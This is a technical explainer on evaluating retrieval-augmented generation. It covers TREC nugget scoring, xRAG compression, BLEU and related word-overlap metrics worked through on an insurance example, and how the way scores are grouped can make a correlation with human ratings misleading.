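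On 4,719 biomedical questions, this rating correlated with RAGChecker's recall at only r = 0.50, even though the same model judged both. The rating differed significantly between systems in 13 of 15 pairs, compared with 12 for RAGChecker's recall. The full set of five CCRS ratings also ran about five times faster than RAGChecker. But the study has no human ratings, so it can't show which of the two measures is more accurate. Separating systems is weak evidence of a score's quality, because a score that only measured length could do it too.

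The judge's completeness rating also correlated with the CCRS score for correctness (r = 0.76). Muhamed sees this as expected, since complete answers tend to be correct. It may also mean that both scores reflect a single overall judgment of the answer.

### Nuggets from relevant documents

A reference answer contains only what its writer thought to include. TREC's assessors instead build the list from the documents. In a procedure that dates from 2003, they read the relevant documents, write down the facts that an answer might contain, and mark as vital those that a good answer must contain. The other facts are "okay", meaning worthwhile but not essential. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the procedure for TREC 2024 with a tool called AutoNuggetizer. It works as follows:

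1. A language model grades passages for relevance, and the tool keeps those that are at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o goes through these passages and repeatedly updates a list of up to 30 nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long, in order of importance.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay. The tool sorts the list by importance and keeps the first 20.
4. GPT-4o reads a system's answer and labels each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported by it.

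Two scores follow from the labels:

all-strict = (fully supported nuggets) / (all nuggets)

vital-strict = (fully supported vital nuggets) / (all vital nuggets)

"Strict" means that a partially supported nugget gets no credit. Suppose the insurance policy yields two nuggets, "water damage is covered for two years" and "frost damage is excluded". Answer B has an all-strict score of 0.5. Its vital-strict score is 1 if GPT-4o labels the frost nugget okay and 0.5 if it labels it vital. "Okay" seems right because the customer asked only how long water damage is covered, but the frost exclusion might be vital to a customer whose pipes had burst in a frost.

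The score can depend heavily on one such label. Pradeep and colleagues print five of the automatic nuggets for a TREC 2024 question, "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", with GPT-4o's verdicts on one answer. GPT-4o marked two of the four vital nuggets as fully supported, which would give a vital-strict score of 0.5 on this sample. It marked another vital nugget, "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms", as only partially supported, although the answer says the rulers exchanged captives for European goods that were often luxury items or weapons, and mentions guns elsewhere. Full credit for that nugget would have raised the score to 0.75.

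The list of nuggets can also be redundant. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) includes all 15 nuggets for this question. Two of them, both labelled vital, are "African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves" and "African rulers captured slaves from raids and wars". An answer that mentions wars can earn credit twice for nearly the same fact, although GPT-4o is prompted to avoid redundancy.

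#### Automatic and human nuggets at TREC 2024

NIST's assessors judged 45 submissions on 56 questions. For each of 36 questions, GPT-4o drafted 30 nuggets without importance labels, and an assessor added, removed or merged nuggets. This took about an hour per question. For each of the other 20, an assessor wrote the list from scratch, which took about two and a half hours. The assessor who prepared each list then compared it with every answer to that question, without seeing the model's labels.

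Pradeep and colleagues compared these human scores with the fully automatic ones. Kendall's τ between the system-level scores was as follows.

| Human procedure | Vital-strict | All-strict |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor edits GPT-4o's draft (36 questions) | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Assessor writes the list (20 questions) | 0.727 | 0.758 |

Ranking 45 submissions means ordering 990 pairs. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.887 would mean that the automatic scores reversed about 56 of them, and a τ of 0.727 would mean about 135.

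Part of the gap between the rows comes from the smaller number of questions. On a 20-question subset of the edited lists, τ was 0.826 for vital nuggets and 0.838 for all nuggets, which accounts for roughly two fifths of the drop. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain the rest, since assessors who start from GPT-4o's draft probably end up with a similar list. If so, the lower row is the fairer test of full automation.

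Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. When each question-submission pair counted as a separate observation, τ ranged from 0.297 to 0.438. Agreement is lower at this level because errors that average out over many questions remain visible in single answers. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions, whose nugget lists may differ in difficulty. When Pradeep and colleagues calculated τ within each question and averaged the results, it ranged from 0.360 to 0.539. They conclude that the method is inadequate for debugging individual answers.

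Much of this disagreement came from the lists. When GPT-4o only had to compare the answers with lists that assessors had edited, the average within-question τ for vital nuggets rose from 0.490 to 0.662, and the τ over all combinations rose from 0.328 to 0.599. A team with a fixed set of test questions could therefore pay people to prepare the lists once and leave the comparisons to a model. At a τ of 0.662, about one pair of answers in six would still be in the wrong order.

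#### Was GPT-4o strict or lenient?

On the edited lists, assessors marked 35.6% of nuggets as fully supported and 6.6% as partially supported. For the same lists and answers, GPT-4o marked 27.2% as fully supported and 18.7% as partially supported. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the model is stricter than the assessors, but caution that a different prompt or model might give different results.

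GPT-4o looked lenient when it graded citations in the same campaign. On both tasks, it used the middle label, partial support, far more than the assessors did, which helps explain the difference between the two results. Partial support earns half a point in the citation scores and nothing in the strict nugget scores. If it also earned half a point for nuggets, GPT-4o's average on the edited lists would be about 37% and the assessors' 39%, a gap of two points instead of eight.

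When GPT-4o marked a nugget as fully supported, the assessor agreed almost nine times in ten. But GPT-4o gave that label to only two thirds of the nuggets the assessors considered fully supported. Counting only matches on full support and no support, GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 71% of labels for the edited lists and 76% for the handwritten ones. The label shares imply kappas of at least 0.50 and 0.56 respectively, clearly higher than the 0.33 for GPT-4o's citation labels.

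#### TREC 2025

For the 2025 campaign, four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 Thinking 32B) proposed nuggets separately. GPT-4.1 then merged the lists and compared the answers with the merged list. Upadhyay and colleagues also report sub-narrative coverage, the share of a request's sub-questions for which the answer fully supports at least one nugget. This measure is easier to satisfy, and the top submission covered 70% of the sub-questions while stating 39% of the vital nuggets.

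NIST's assessors compared the nuggets by hand with the answers from 20 submissions on 22 requests. The table compares their vital-strict scores with those from three versions that are more automated. The averages and τ values are calculated from Upadhyay and colleagues' listed scores, which are rounded to two decimals.

| Who graded the passages | Who made the nuggets | Who checked the answers | Average score | τ with the first row |
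|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Models, then assessors | Assessors | 0.25 | – |
| Assessors | Models, then assessors | GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Assessors | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Models | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

Upadhyay and colleagues find that the vital scores scatter less around the manual ones as people take over more of the steps. Agreement on the ranking of the 20 submissions does not improve as steadily. Full automation reversed 15 of the 190 pairs in the manual ranking, and human passage grades with automatic nuggets reversed 19, a difference too small to mean much. For sub-narrative coverage, system-level agreement was lower when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4.1 checked the answers than when the nuggets were generated automatically from passages that people had graded.

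The average scores in the first two rows are more striking because both rows use the same nuggets. GPT-4.1 scored all 20 submissions higher than the assessors did, whereas a year earlier GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors. Nugget scores from different campaigns therefore can't be compared unless the judge is the same.

The score depends at least as much on the list of nuggets. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), which reports the track's official results alongside one team's, gives a median vital-strict score on a batch of 25 requests of 0.488 with manual nuggets and 0.155 with automatic ones.

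TREC 2025 also tested how well models grade passages for relevance, the step that decides which passages supply the nuggets. Assessors graded each passage from 0 to 4 according to how many sub-questions it addressed. The best of the 36 automatic entries, based on GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same grade as the assessors in only 34% of cases, with a kappa of 0.21. An entry that used GPT-5 did so in 29%, with a kappa of 0.10.

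The automatic nugget step depends only on whether a passage should score above 0, so confusing a 2 with a 3 does no harm there. That may be why the results in the last row of the table are still good.

### What survives when a system compresses the context

Information preservation has a narrower meaning in work on prompt compression, where a system shortens the retrieved text before the writing model receives it, to save computation. There it means how much of the original text remains available to that model, and the original text serves as the list.

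It is easy to check what information a compressed passage preserves if it is still readable text, but methods such as xRAG turn the passage into a vector, a list of numbers that takes the place of a single token in the prompt. In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) therefore had the writing model, Mistral-7B, reconstruct the original passage from the vector. They compared the reconstruction with the original using BERTScore and counted how many named entities, such as people, dates and numbers, reappeared exactly.

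The entity count is more informative than BERTScore, which can miss lost details. "The policy covers water damage for several years" is close enough in meaning to the original sentence that it could get a good BERTScore, but it omits the two years. xRAG's vectors mostly captured the general topic. With one vector for a whole text that was not in the training data, the reconstructions had an average BERTScore of 0.66 and kept 28% of the entities. They kept 19% with one vector per sentence, and only 12% on texts from the training data.

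Łajewska and colleagues then retrained xRAG, first on single sentences and then on longer texts split into sentences. With one vector per sentence, the retrained version preserved about 50% of entities, compared with 13% for their reproduction of the original method. The share of plain numbers preserved rose from 9% to 50%.

Neither measure shows whether the facts are right. For example, the reconstruction "Frost damage is covered for two years" keeps the period but reverses the exclusion. A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the vector may still contain it in a form the model can't read. In a RAG system the effect is the same either way, because the same model has to write the answer.

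### Longer answers, shorter answers

Adding text to an answer can raise its recall while lowering its faithfulness. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, nine of which the context supports, and states four of the ten facts on the list. Its faithfulness is 0.9 and its recall is 0.4. If the system adds five claims, of which only three are supported, and those three state new facts from the list, recall rises to 0.7 but faithfulness falls to 12/15 = 0.8. If the system instead cuts the original answer to one supported fact from the list, faithfulness rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.1.

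Adding claims to an answer lowers its faithfulness only if the new claims have weaker support than the old ones. It almost never lowers recall, because the list of nuggets has a fixed length. A score based only on nuggets therefore rewards longer answers. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* reports that longer answers to the same request tended to cover more. The average Spearman correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 on one batch of requests, where people had written the rubric, and 0.72 on another, with automatic nuggets. Organisers limit this effect by capping answers at 400 words, as in the TREC 2024 and 2025 tracks, or by scoring only the first 300 words, as at LiveRAG.

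Results from TREC 2025 suggest that many systems give up one quality for the other. Of the 20 submissions whose nuggets the assessors checked by hand, the four with the best citation support came 15th, 16th, 17th and 20th on vital nuggets. But this trade-off is not inevitable, and some submissions did badly on both. At LiveRAG, the teams Magikarp and AugmentRAG-TUD had almost the same faithfulness score, 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1, but finished first and last of the 13 teams in their session on correctness.

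Developers can sometimes improve faithfulness and context utilization together. When Ru and colleagues explicitly told the writing models to be faithful and to use all the relevant context, faithfulness rose from 92.2% to 93.6% and context utilization from 59.2% to 63.7%. The share of claims that were incorrect but came from the retrieved text also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%. A model that copies more from its sources also copies more that is wrong or irrelevant, and this doesn't lower its faithfulness score because the context supports those claims.

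Łajewska and colleagues retrained xRAG, a compression method, to use one vector per sentence. The retrained version preserved far more entities than the original, but its answers were less faithful to the source text on three of five datasets.

An evaluator who wants a single ranking has to decide how to weigh support against nugget coverage. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which covers a related report-writing task, combines sentence support and nugget coverage in an F1 score, and counts a nugget only if the report cites a source for it. The same formula gives 0.11 to the TREC RAG submission that had the best support (0.84) but stated almost none of the vital nuggets (0.06). The submission with the highest nugget score gets 0.37, based on 0.36 for support and 0.39 for nuggets. A simple average would have put the first submission ahead, at 0.45 against 0.38.

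## What do BLEU and the other baselines measure?

Researchers at IBM designed BLEU as a cheap way to score machine translation without a person reading the output. People who evaluate RAG systems have adopted BLEU and several related measures, often as baselines to compare with their language-model judges.

The insurance example again uses its short reference answer, "the policy covers water damage for two years". Answer A is "the policy covers water damage for ten years", which has the wrong duration. Answer B is "flooding is insured for 24 months", which is correct.

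### BLEU step by step

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, BLEU takes all the n-grams in the answer and calculates the share that also occur in the reference answer:

p_n = (answer n-grams that match the reference) / (all n-grams in the answer)

An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, called clipping, the answer "the the the the" would have a perfect p_1. With clipping, its p_1 is 1/4, because the reference contains "the" only once.

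The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

BP = min(1, e^(1 − r/c))

Here c is the number of words in the answer and r the number in the reference. Without the penalty, BLEU would favour fragments. For example, the fragment "the policy covers water" has all four precisions equal to 1, but it has half as many words as the reference, so its BLEU is e^(−1), or 0.37.

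| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| p_1 | 7/8 | 1/6 |
| p_2 | 5/7 | 0/5 |
| p_3 | 4/6 | 0/4 |
| p_4 | 3/5 | 0/3 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.72 |
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0 |

The wrong answer scores 0.71 and the correct one scores 0. BLEU also does not account for which words matter. The correct answer "the policy includes water damage for two years" scores only 0.59, lower than answer A's 0.71. Both differ from the reference by one word, but "includes" is near the middle of the sentence, so it breaks more of the longer n-grams than "ten" does near the end.

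### Whole test sets and single answers

BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets. The standard calculation adds up the matches and the n-gram totals over all the sentences before dividing, and in a large test set some sentence nearly always has a matching 4-gram. If answers A and B were the entire test set, the pooled BLEU would be 0.38, because B's zeros would lower the score without making it zero.

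For a single answer, one precision of 0 makes the whole score 0. Evaluators therefore use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven ways to do this. One counts 0.1 of a match wherever there is none, which gives answer B a score of 0.03. Another counts 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 of a match for successive zeros, which gives 0.06. A third adds 1 to both the matches and the totals for n = 2 to 4, which gives 0.14. Readers therefore can't fully interpret a BLEU score for a single answer unless the paper names the smoothing method.

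In Chen and Cherry's tests on translations into English, smoothing helped somewhat, but BLEU was still a poor measure of individual sentences. Kendall's τ between sentence scores and human preferences was 0.165 without smoothing and at most 0.236 with it. BLEU was useful for ranking whole translation systems, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.887 whether or not smoothing was used.

Other settings change the score too. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the same translations using different common methods of splitting text into words. The scores differed by up to 1.8 points on the 0–100 scale that translation researchers use, which is more than the improvement many papers report. Adding a second reference translation raised one system's score from 22.04 to 25.25. Post released sacreBLEU, a tool that processes the text in one standard way and prints a short record of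 the settings.

### Other ways to count shared words

ROUGE is a family of measures introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. This series has seven words for answer A and one for answer B. Dividing that count by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. Many evaluators combine the two as F1. ROUGE-L doesn't drop to 0 when there is no matching 4-gram, and its recall is lower when the answer omits part of the reference, but it can't detect paraphrases.

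Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, set out to repair several of BLEU's weaknesses. They argued that the brevity penalty doesn't make up for the lack of recall, and that the geometric mean can make scores for single sentences meaningless. METEOR pairs up individual words, first identical ones, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms from a dictionary. From the precision P and recall R of these pairs it computes

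F_mean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

score = F_mean × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

The first formula gives recall nine times the weight of precision. The second lowers the score if the matched words are scattered. A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Answer A has seven matched words in two chunks, because "ten" separates "years" from the rest, and scores 0.86. Answer B has one matched word and scores 0.06. If the synonym dictionary also paired "insured" with "covers", B would score 0.13. No synonym dictionary pairs "24 months" with "two years", because that takes arithmetic.

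Question-answering benchmarks mostly use exact match and token F1. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a widely used set of questions with short answers, describes both. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 combines the precision and recall of the answer's words against the reference, ignoring word order. Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and use the best match when a question has several reference answers. *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses both for short answers, but also converts the text to lowercase first.

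Token recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the system's answer. Unlike token F1, it does not fall when the answer contains extra words. If the reference is "two years" and the system writes "the policy covers water damage for two years", exact match is 0 and token F1 is 0.44, but token recall is 1. A bad answer can also have a recall of 1, such as "ten years, not two" or a list of every possible period.

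Some evaluators require the whole reference answer to appear as an unbroken string. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) uses this test for one of its datasets, under the name exact match recall. If the reference answer were "two years", a response of "ten years, not two years" would pass, while "ten years, not two" would fail.

With the full reference sentence, the scores are as follows.

| Measure | Answer A (wrong) | Answer B (correct) |
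|---|---|---|
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0.71 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| METEOR, no synonyms found | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Token F1 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Token recall | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |

### Measures that use a trained model

BERTScore measures how similar words are instead of requiring exact matches. The language model BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. To get precision, BERTScore matches each vector in the answer with the most similar one in the reference and averages the similarities. To get recall, it matches each vector in the reference with the most similar one in the answer and averages those. Answer B can now get credit because "months" is close to "years" and "flooding" is close to "water". Unfortunately, "ten" is also close to "two", since number words occur in similar contexts, so answer A should still score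 very high.

Embedding similarity turns each whole text into one vector, commonly with a model such as Sentence-BERT. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It is good for detecting that two texts have the same topic. But Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of evaluation measures, warn that sentences with opposite meanings can get similar vectors, for example when they differ only in a "not", as in "frost damage is excluded" and "frost damage is not excluded".

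An entailment model is a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another, so in principle it can accept answer B and reject answer A. It also tests one direction at a time, which suits RAG. An evaluator can check faithfulness by testing whether the context implies the answer, and information preservation by testing whether the answer implies each claim in the reference answer. *Cite Pretrain* uses the second check on long answers, with three claims from each reference answer.

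An entailment model does something close to what a judge does. The main difference is that it is usually small and trained for one task, so it takes less compute to run but is more likely to fail on text unlike its training data. Other specialised classifiers have the same limitation, such as BEM, a BERT model trained to decide whether the system's answer is equivalent to the reference answer, given the question.

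### What BLEU leaves out

BLEU against a reference answer can't measure faithfulness, because the calculation doesn't use the context. If the context were the outdated policy, answer A would be faithful, but its BLEU would still be 0.71. If the system had invented the reference answer without any support in the context, that answer's BLEU would be 1.

BLEU doesn't directly measure information preservation either, because it doesn't count the facts in the reference that are missing from the answer. The brevity penalty lowers the score of an answer with a missing fact only if the answer is also too short. Suppose we use the fuller reference, "The policy covers water damage for two years. Frost damage is excluded", and ignore punctuation and capitals. The answer "the policy covers water damage for two years" has four perfect precisions, but the penalty lowers its BLEU to 0.61. If the system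 adds the invented words "and fire damage for five", the penalty disappears but the precisions fall, and BLEU is 0.58. The scores hardly differ, even though both answers omit the frost exclusion and the second also contains an invented claim.

An evaluator could use the context as the reference instead. BLEU would then compare the answer with the right text for faithfulness, but its brevity penalty would reduce the score of every normal answer to almost 0. For a 100-word answer and a 1,000-word context, the penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − 10), or about 0.0001. ROUGE-L and token F1 have a milder form of this problem because their recall falls when the answer doesn't repeat most of the context.

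Dropping the brevity penalty and recall leaves precision, the share of the answer's words or phrases that occur in the context. Precision is related to faithfulness, but it measures copying. In the insurance example, single-word precision, ignoring articles, is 0.86 for answer A and 0.33 for answer B. The answer "the policy covers frost damage for two years" scores 1 because every word occurs in the context, even though the policy excludes frost damage according to that context.

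### Word counts against human ratings in 2023

Precision and recall on single words are crude measures, but they did surprisingly well in an early test. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues (2023) had Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 answer questions from Wikipedia passages. Graduate students in language processing marked 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. They also judged the faithfulness of another set of answers, meaning whether the passage fully supported each one, and 544 of these entered the analysis.

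The reference answers averaged two or three words in two of the datasets and eleven in the third, while the models often wrote full sentences. As a result, only 22% of the 961 answers that the students considered correct counted as exact matches. Of the same 961 answers, 448 had a token F1 of 0.3 or less, and most of these contained more than the reference did.

The table gives Spearman's ρ between each score and the students' verdicts on individual answers. The automatic score compares the answer with the reference answer for correctness and with the passage for faithfulness.

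| Score | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Token precision | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Token recall | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| Token F1 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| BERTScore, F1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Token recall came close to the GPT-4 judge on correctness. Token precision against the passage, which Adlakha and colleagues call K-Precision, came close to it on faithfulness. K-Precision also did better than a classifier trained to detect hallucinations in dialogue (0.11) and than Q² (0.29), which generates questions and compares the answers using an entailment model. METEOR and ROUGE-L reached 0.48 and 0.46 on correctness. The comparison did not include BLEU.

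The choice of measure could reverse a ranking. On a dataset of questions that people had typed into Google, FiD, a system trained on that dataset, had a token F1 of 54%, compared with 10% for Llama-2. But Llama-2 had the higher token recall, at 59% to FiD's 54%. FiD had learned to write answers in the same short form as the references, which raised its F1.

The faithfulness result needs more caution than the correctness result. The students found 85% of the answers fully supported, so the correlation depends on the small number that were not. It also pools four models that write very different answers. Flan-T5 had by far the highest K-Precision, and if its answers were also the most faithful, some of K-Precision's correlation could come from Flan-T5's style. Partial correlations like those Fu and colleagues used would have removed that part. The judges were 2023 models, so the small gap between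 word counts and GPT-4 is weak evidence about current judges.

Later work on RAG shows that K-Precision can be misleading. In *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), an ordinary RAG system had a K-Precision of 0.76 on one dataset, while variants that first select relevant text and then write from it had 0.69 to 0.70. Language-model judges rated these systems differently, and the paper attributes the discrepancy to K-Precision rewarding verbatim quotation.

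*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) applies the same two ideas to the points an answer makes instead of its words. Its K-Precision measures whether the documents discuss every point in the answer, and its recall measures whether the answer includes every point in the reference. These scores don't depend on wording, but unlike word matching, they need a human or model judge to decide when two points are the same.

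### Where the older measures are good enough

The older measures take very little computation, so a developer can score a hundred thousand answers after every change to a system. Those that only count words also give the same result every time with the same settings. A commercial judge may change without notice or disappear, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores.

Word-overlap measures such as BLEU use no judge model that could favour answers from related models, but the reference answers can introduce a similar bias. If GPT-4 wrote the references, as it did in part for RAGChecker's benchmark, these measures may favour systems that phrase things as GPT-4 does.

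Metrics that count matching words work best when there are few acceptable ways to phrase the answer, such as a date, a name or a policy number. Oliva and colleagues also consider them especially useful for short outputs and for text that must closely match a reference. Exact match is strict even for short answers. When *SQuAD* scored one person's short answers against other people's, exact match was only 77.0% and token F1 was 86.8%. People mostly disagreed about whether to include inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

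Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) provide a recent and much larger example in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. They gave four models one to five documents about fictional events and asked for the shortest correct answer. Qwen2.5-32B judged 171,228 answers against reference answers with a median length of two words. It never rejected an exact match, but it also accepted answers that were not exact matches, and these made up 32% of all answers.

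Exact match would also have hidden the study's main finding. With five documents of different kinds instead of one, the judge accepted 88% of Llama-3.1 8B's answers, up from 73%, and it also accepted more answers from the other three models. Exact match and token F1 gradually fell as the number of documents grew, because the answers got longer. Token recall rose along with the judge's acceptance rate.

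That agreement is partly due to the judge's prompt, which has it accept an answer that contains the reference answer along with other information. Token recall measures nearly the same thing. Ross and colleagues don't compare either score with human ratings in this check, so it can't show which score is right when the two differ. For short factual answers like these, a developer could reasonably accept exact matches automatically and pay for a judge only for the rest.

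## What can a correlation between two scores show?

When several systems answer the same questions, an evaluator can group the scores in different ways before correlating them, and the choice of grouping can determine whether a metric looks good or bad. In the made-up example below, people rate two RAG systems' answers to four questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and a metric scores the same answers on a scale of 0 to 1.

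| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, system A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| People, system B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Metric, system A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Metric, system B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

### Ways to group the scores

Pooled correlation treats the eight answers as one list. With x for the human ratings, y for the metric's scores and bars for their averages, Pearson's correlation is

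r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²) = 1.8 / √(12 × 0.42) ≈ 0.80.

This metric scores system B higher than system A on every question, while people prefer system A. It still looks like a good metric because differences between the questions contribute +2.0 to the sum of 1.8 in the numerator. People and the metric both give question 1 high scores and question 4 low ones. Differences between the systems contribute only −0.2.

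Within-question correlation compares the systems' answers to one question at a time, then averages the coefficients over the questions. Here it is −1. With two systems, the coefficient for each question is 1 or −1, or undefined if there is a tie. Without ties, the average is therefore the share of questions on which the metric orders the systems correctly minus the share on which it reverses them.

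System-level correlation averages each system's scores and then correlates the averages. The result here is also −1, but with two systems it can only be 1 or −1, so the coefficient means little without many more systems.

A fourth option is to correlate the scores across questions separately for each system. In the example, the correlation is 1 for both systems.

The names of these groupings vary. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls them global, input, system and item level, in the order above. Elsewhere, "item-level" can mean only that each observation is one answer, so readers have to check which calculation a paper used.

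Gao and colleagues compared the groupings on 30 sets of human ratings and 32 metrics, 18 of them judges built on OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They repeatedly split the inputs in half at random, ranked the metrics on each half and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. Pooled Pearson correlation gave the most consistent rankings, with an average τ of 0.774, compared with 0.768 for within-question Pearson and 0.698 for system-level Pearson. They conclude that pooled Pearson correlation is the best measure overall, but a consistent ranking can still be wrong. Question difficulty affects both halves of a dataset, so a metric that tracks difficulty could do well on both.

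### When a metric only tracks question difficulty

A developer with a single RAG system has one answer per question, so they can't compute within-question or system-level correlation, only correlation across questions. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, shows how this can mislead with an imaginary metric that measures how hard a question is, regardless of the answer. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so this metric would correlate with human ratings. But it would give every system the same scores, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

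Brabant's own experiment, with 96 questions and one system built on GPT-3.5, may contain a milder case. RAGChecker's claim recall doesn't use the system's answers, yet it correlated at almost 0.7 with people's ratings of those answers. Better retrieval leads to better answers, but Brabant doubts that this explains the whole correlation. The metric may also reflect how hard the question is, or how easily a model can extract the answer from the passages.

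In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) built a metric much like Brabant's imaginary one. They trained a model to predict human ratings of translations using only the source text. The table shows its Pearson correlations with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations from 2023, alongside those of BLEU and GEMBA-MQM, a judge based on GPT-4.

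| Metric | Pooled | Within each source text |
|---|---|---|
| Source text only | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.21 |

When translations of all the source texts were pooled, a model that never saw the translations had a higher correlation than the GPT-4 judge. Within each source text, that model's correlation was zero because it rates all translations of a text the same, while the judge tied for first place among the metrics submitted that year. BLEU's correlation was higher within source texts than in the pooled data, so the pooled figure understates how well BLEU can choose between translations of the same text. RAG questions also differ in difficulty, so pooled correlations should be misleading there too, though the size of the effect may differ.

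Brabant argues that a single-system experiment can at least eliminate metrics that correlate poorly with people. Eliminating them isn't entirely safe if the goal is to compare systems. Suppose another metric gave system A scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the four questions, and system B 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its correlation with people would be −1 for either system alone, yet it would score the better system higher on every question.

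#### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to have people rate answers from at least two systems and to use within-question correlation. Brabant recommends choosing systems representative of those the metric will later compare, and warns that each additional system makes annotation more expensive. An evaluator can also subtract each question's average score from the scores for that question before pooling them. In the example, this changes the pooled correlation from 0.80 to −1.

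Another option is to collect preferences between pairs of answers to the same question, as Es and colleagues did with WikiEval, and count how often the metric scores the preferred answer higher. The metric in the example would get none of the four pairs right. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) instead correlates score differences between pairs of translations of the same text. A metric that uses only the source text again gets 0.000.

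Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of its difficulty, but the answers can still differ in length or style. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), predictors that used only the surface form of the two answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the preference labels in five public datasets. A judge can therefore agree with many human choices without assessing the content. Its agreement also depends on which pairs the evaluator selects. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that judges become more accurate as the gap in quality between the two answers grows.

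The right grouping depends on how the developer will use the metric. System-level correlation is suitable for choosing between systems, provided there are enough of them. But a high system-level correlation doesn't mean that the metric can grade individual answers, as the earlier results for TREC's automatic nuggets and for BLEU in translation showed.

Pooled correlation is relevant when a developer wants to flag every answer below a fixed score, because that threshold has to work across questions. The developer should then check that the metric does better than a model given only the question.

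### Correlation is not agreement

A correlation can't show whether a judge is lenient, as the earlier example of adding 20 points to a judge's scores showed. An evaluator can check this with a Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between two raters' scores for each answer against their average. The mean difference is called the bias. The limits of agreement are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them fall within these limits.

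*Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (Rackauckas, Câmara and Zavrel, 2024) used such a plot to compare a language-model judge with experts at the chipmaker Infineon. The judge rated answers about the company's products from 0 to 2 for relevance, accuracy, completeness and precision. The bias was 0.12, so the judge was slightly more lenient than the experts on average. But the limits of agreement ran from −1.17 to 1.41, which is wide for a scale that spans only two points. If the judge and the experts gave only whole-number scores and never differed by more than one point, they disagreed on about 45% of the ratings.

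The correlations were moderate, with a τ of 0.56 and a ρ of 0.59. Rackauckas and colleagues conclude that the judge is unreliable for individual ratings but useful for ranking systems. The correlations only weakly support the claim about ranking, because they pool all four criteria and both types of system. Some of the correlation could come from one criterion receiving higher scores than another. The experts also had no clear favourite, since they rated one type of system significantly better on completeness and the other on precision.

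Judges can correlate similarly with human scores and still differ widely in the scores they give. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen grade 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest judge's average score was 219 points below the most lenient judge's. A fixed pass mark would give very different results for the same essays depending on the judge.

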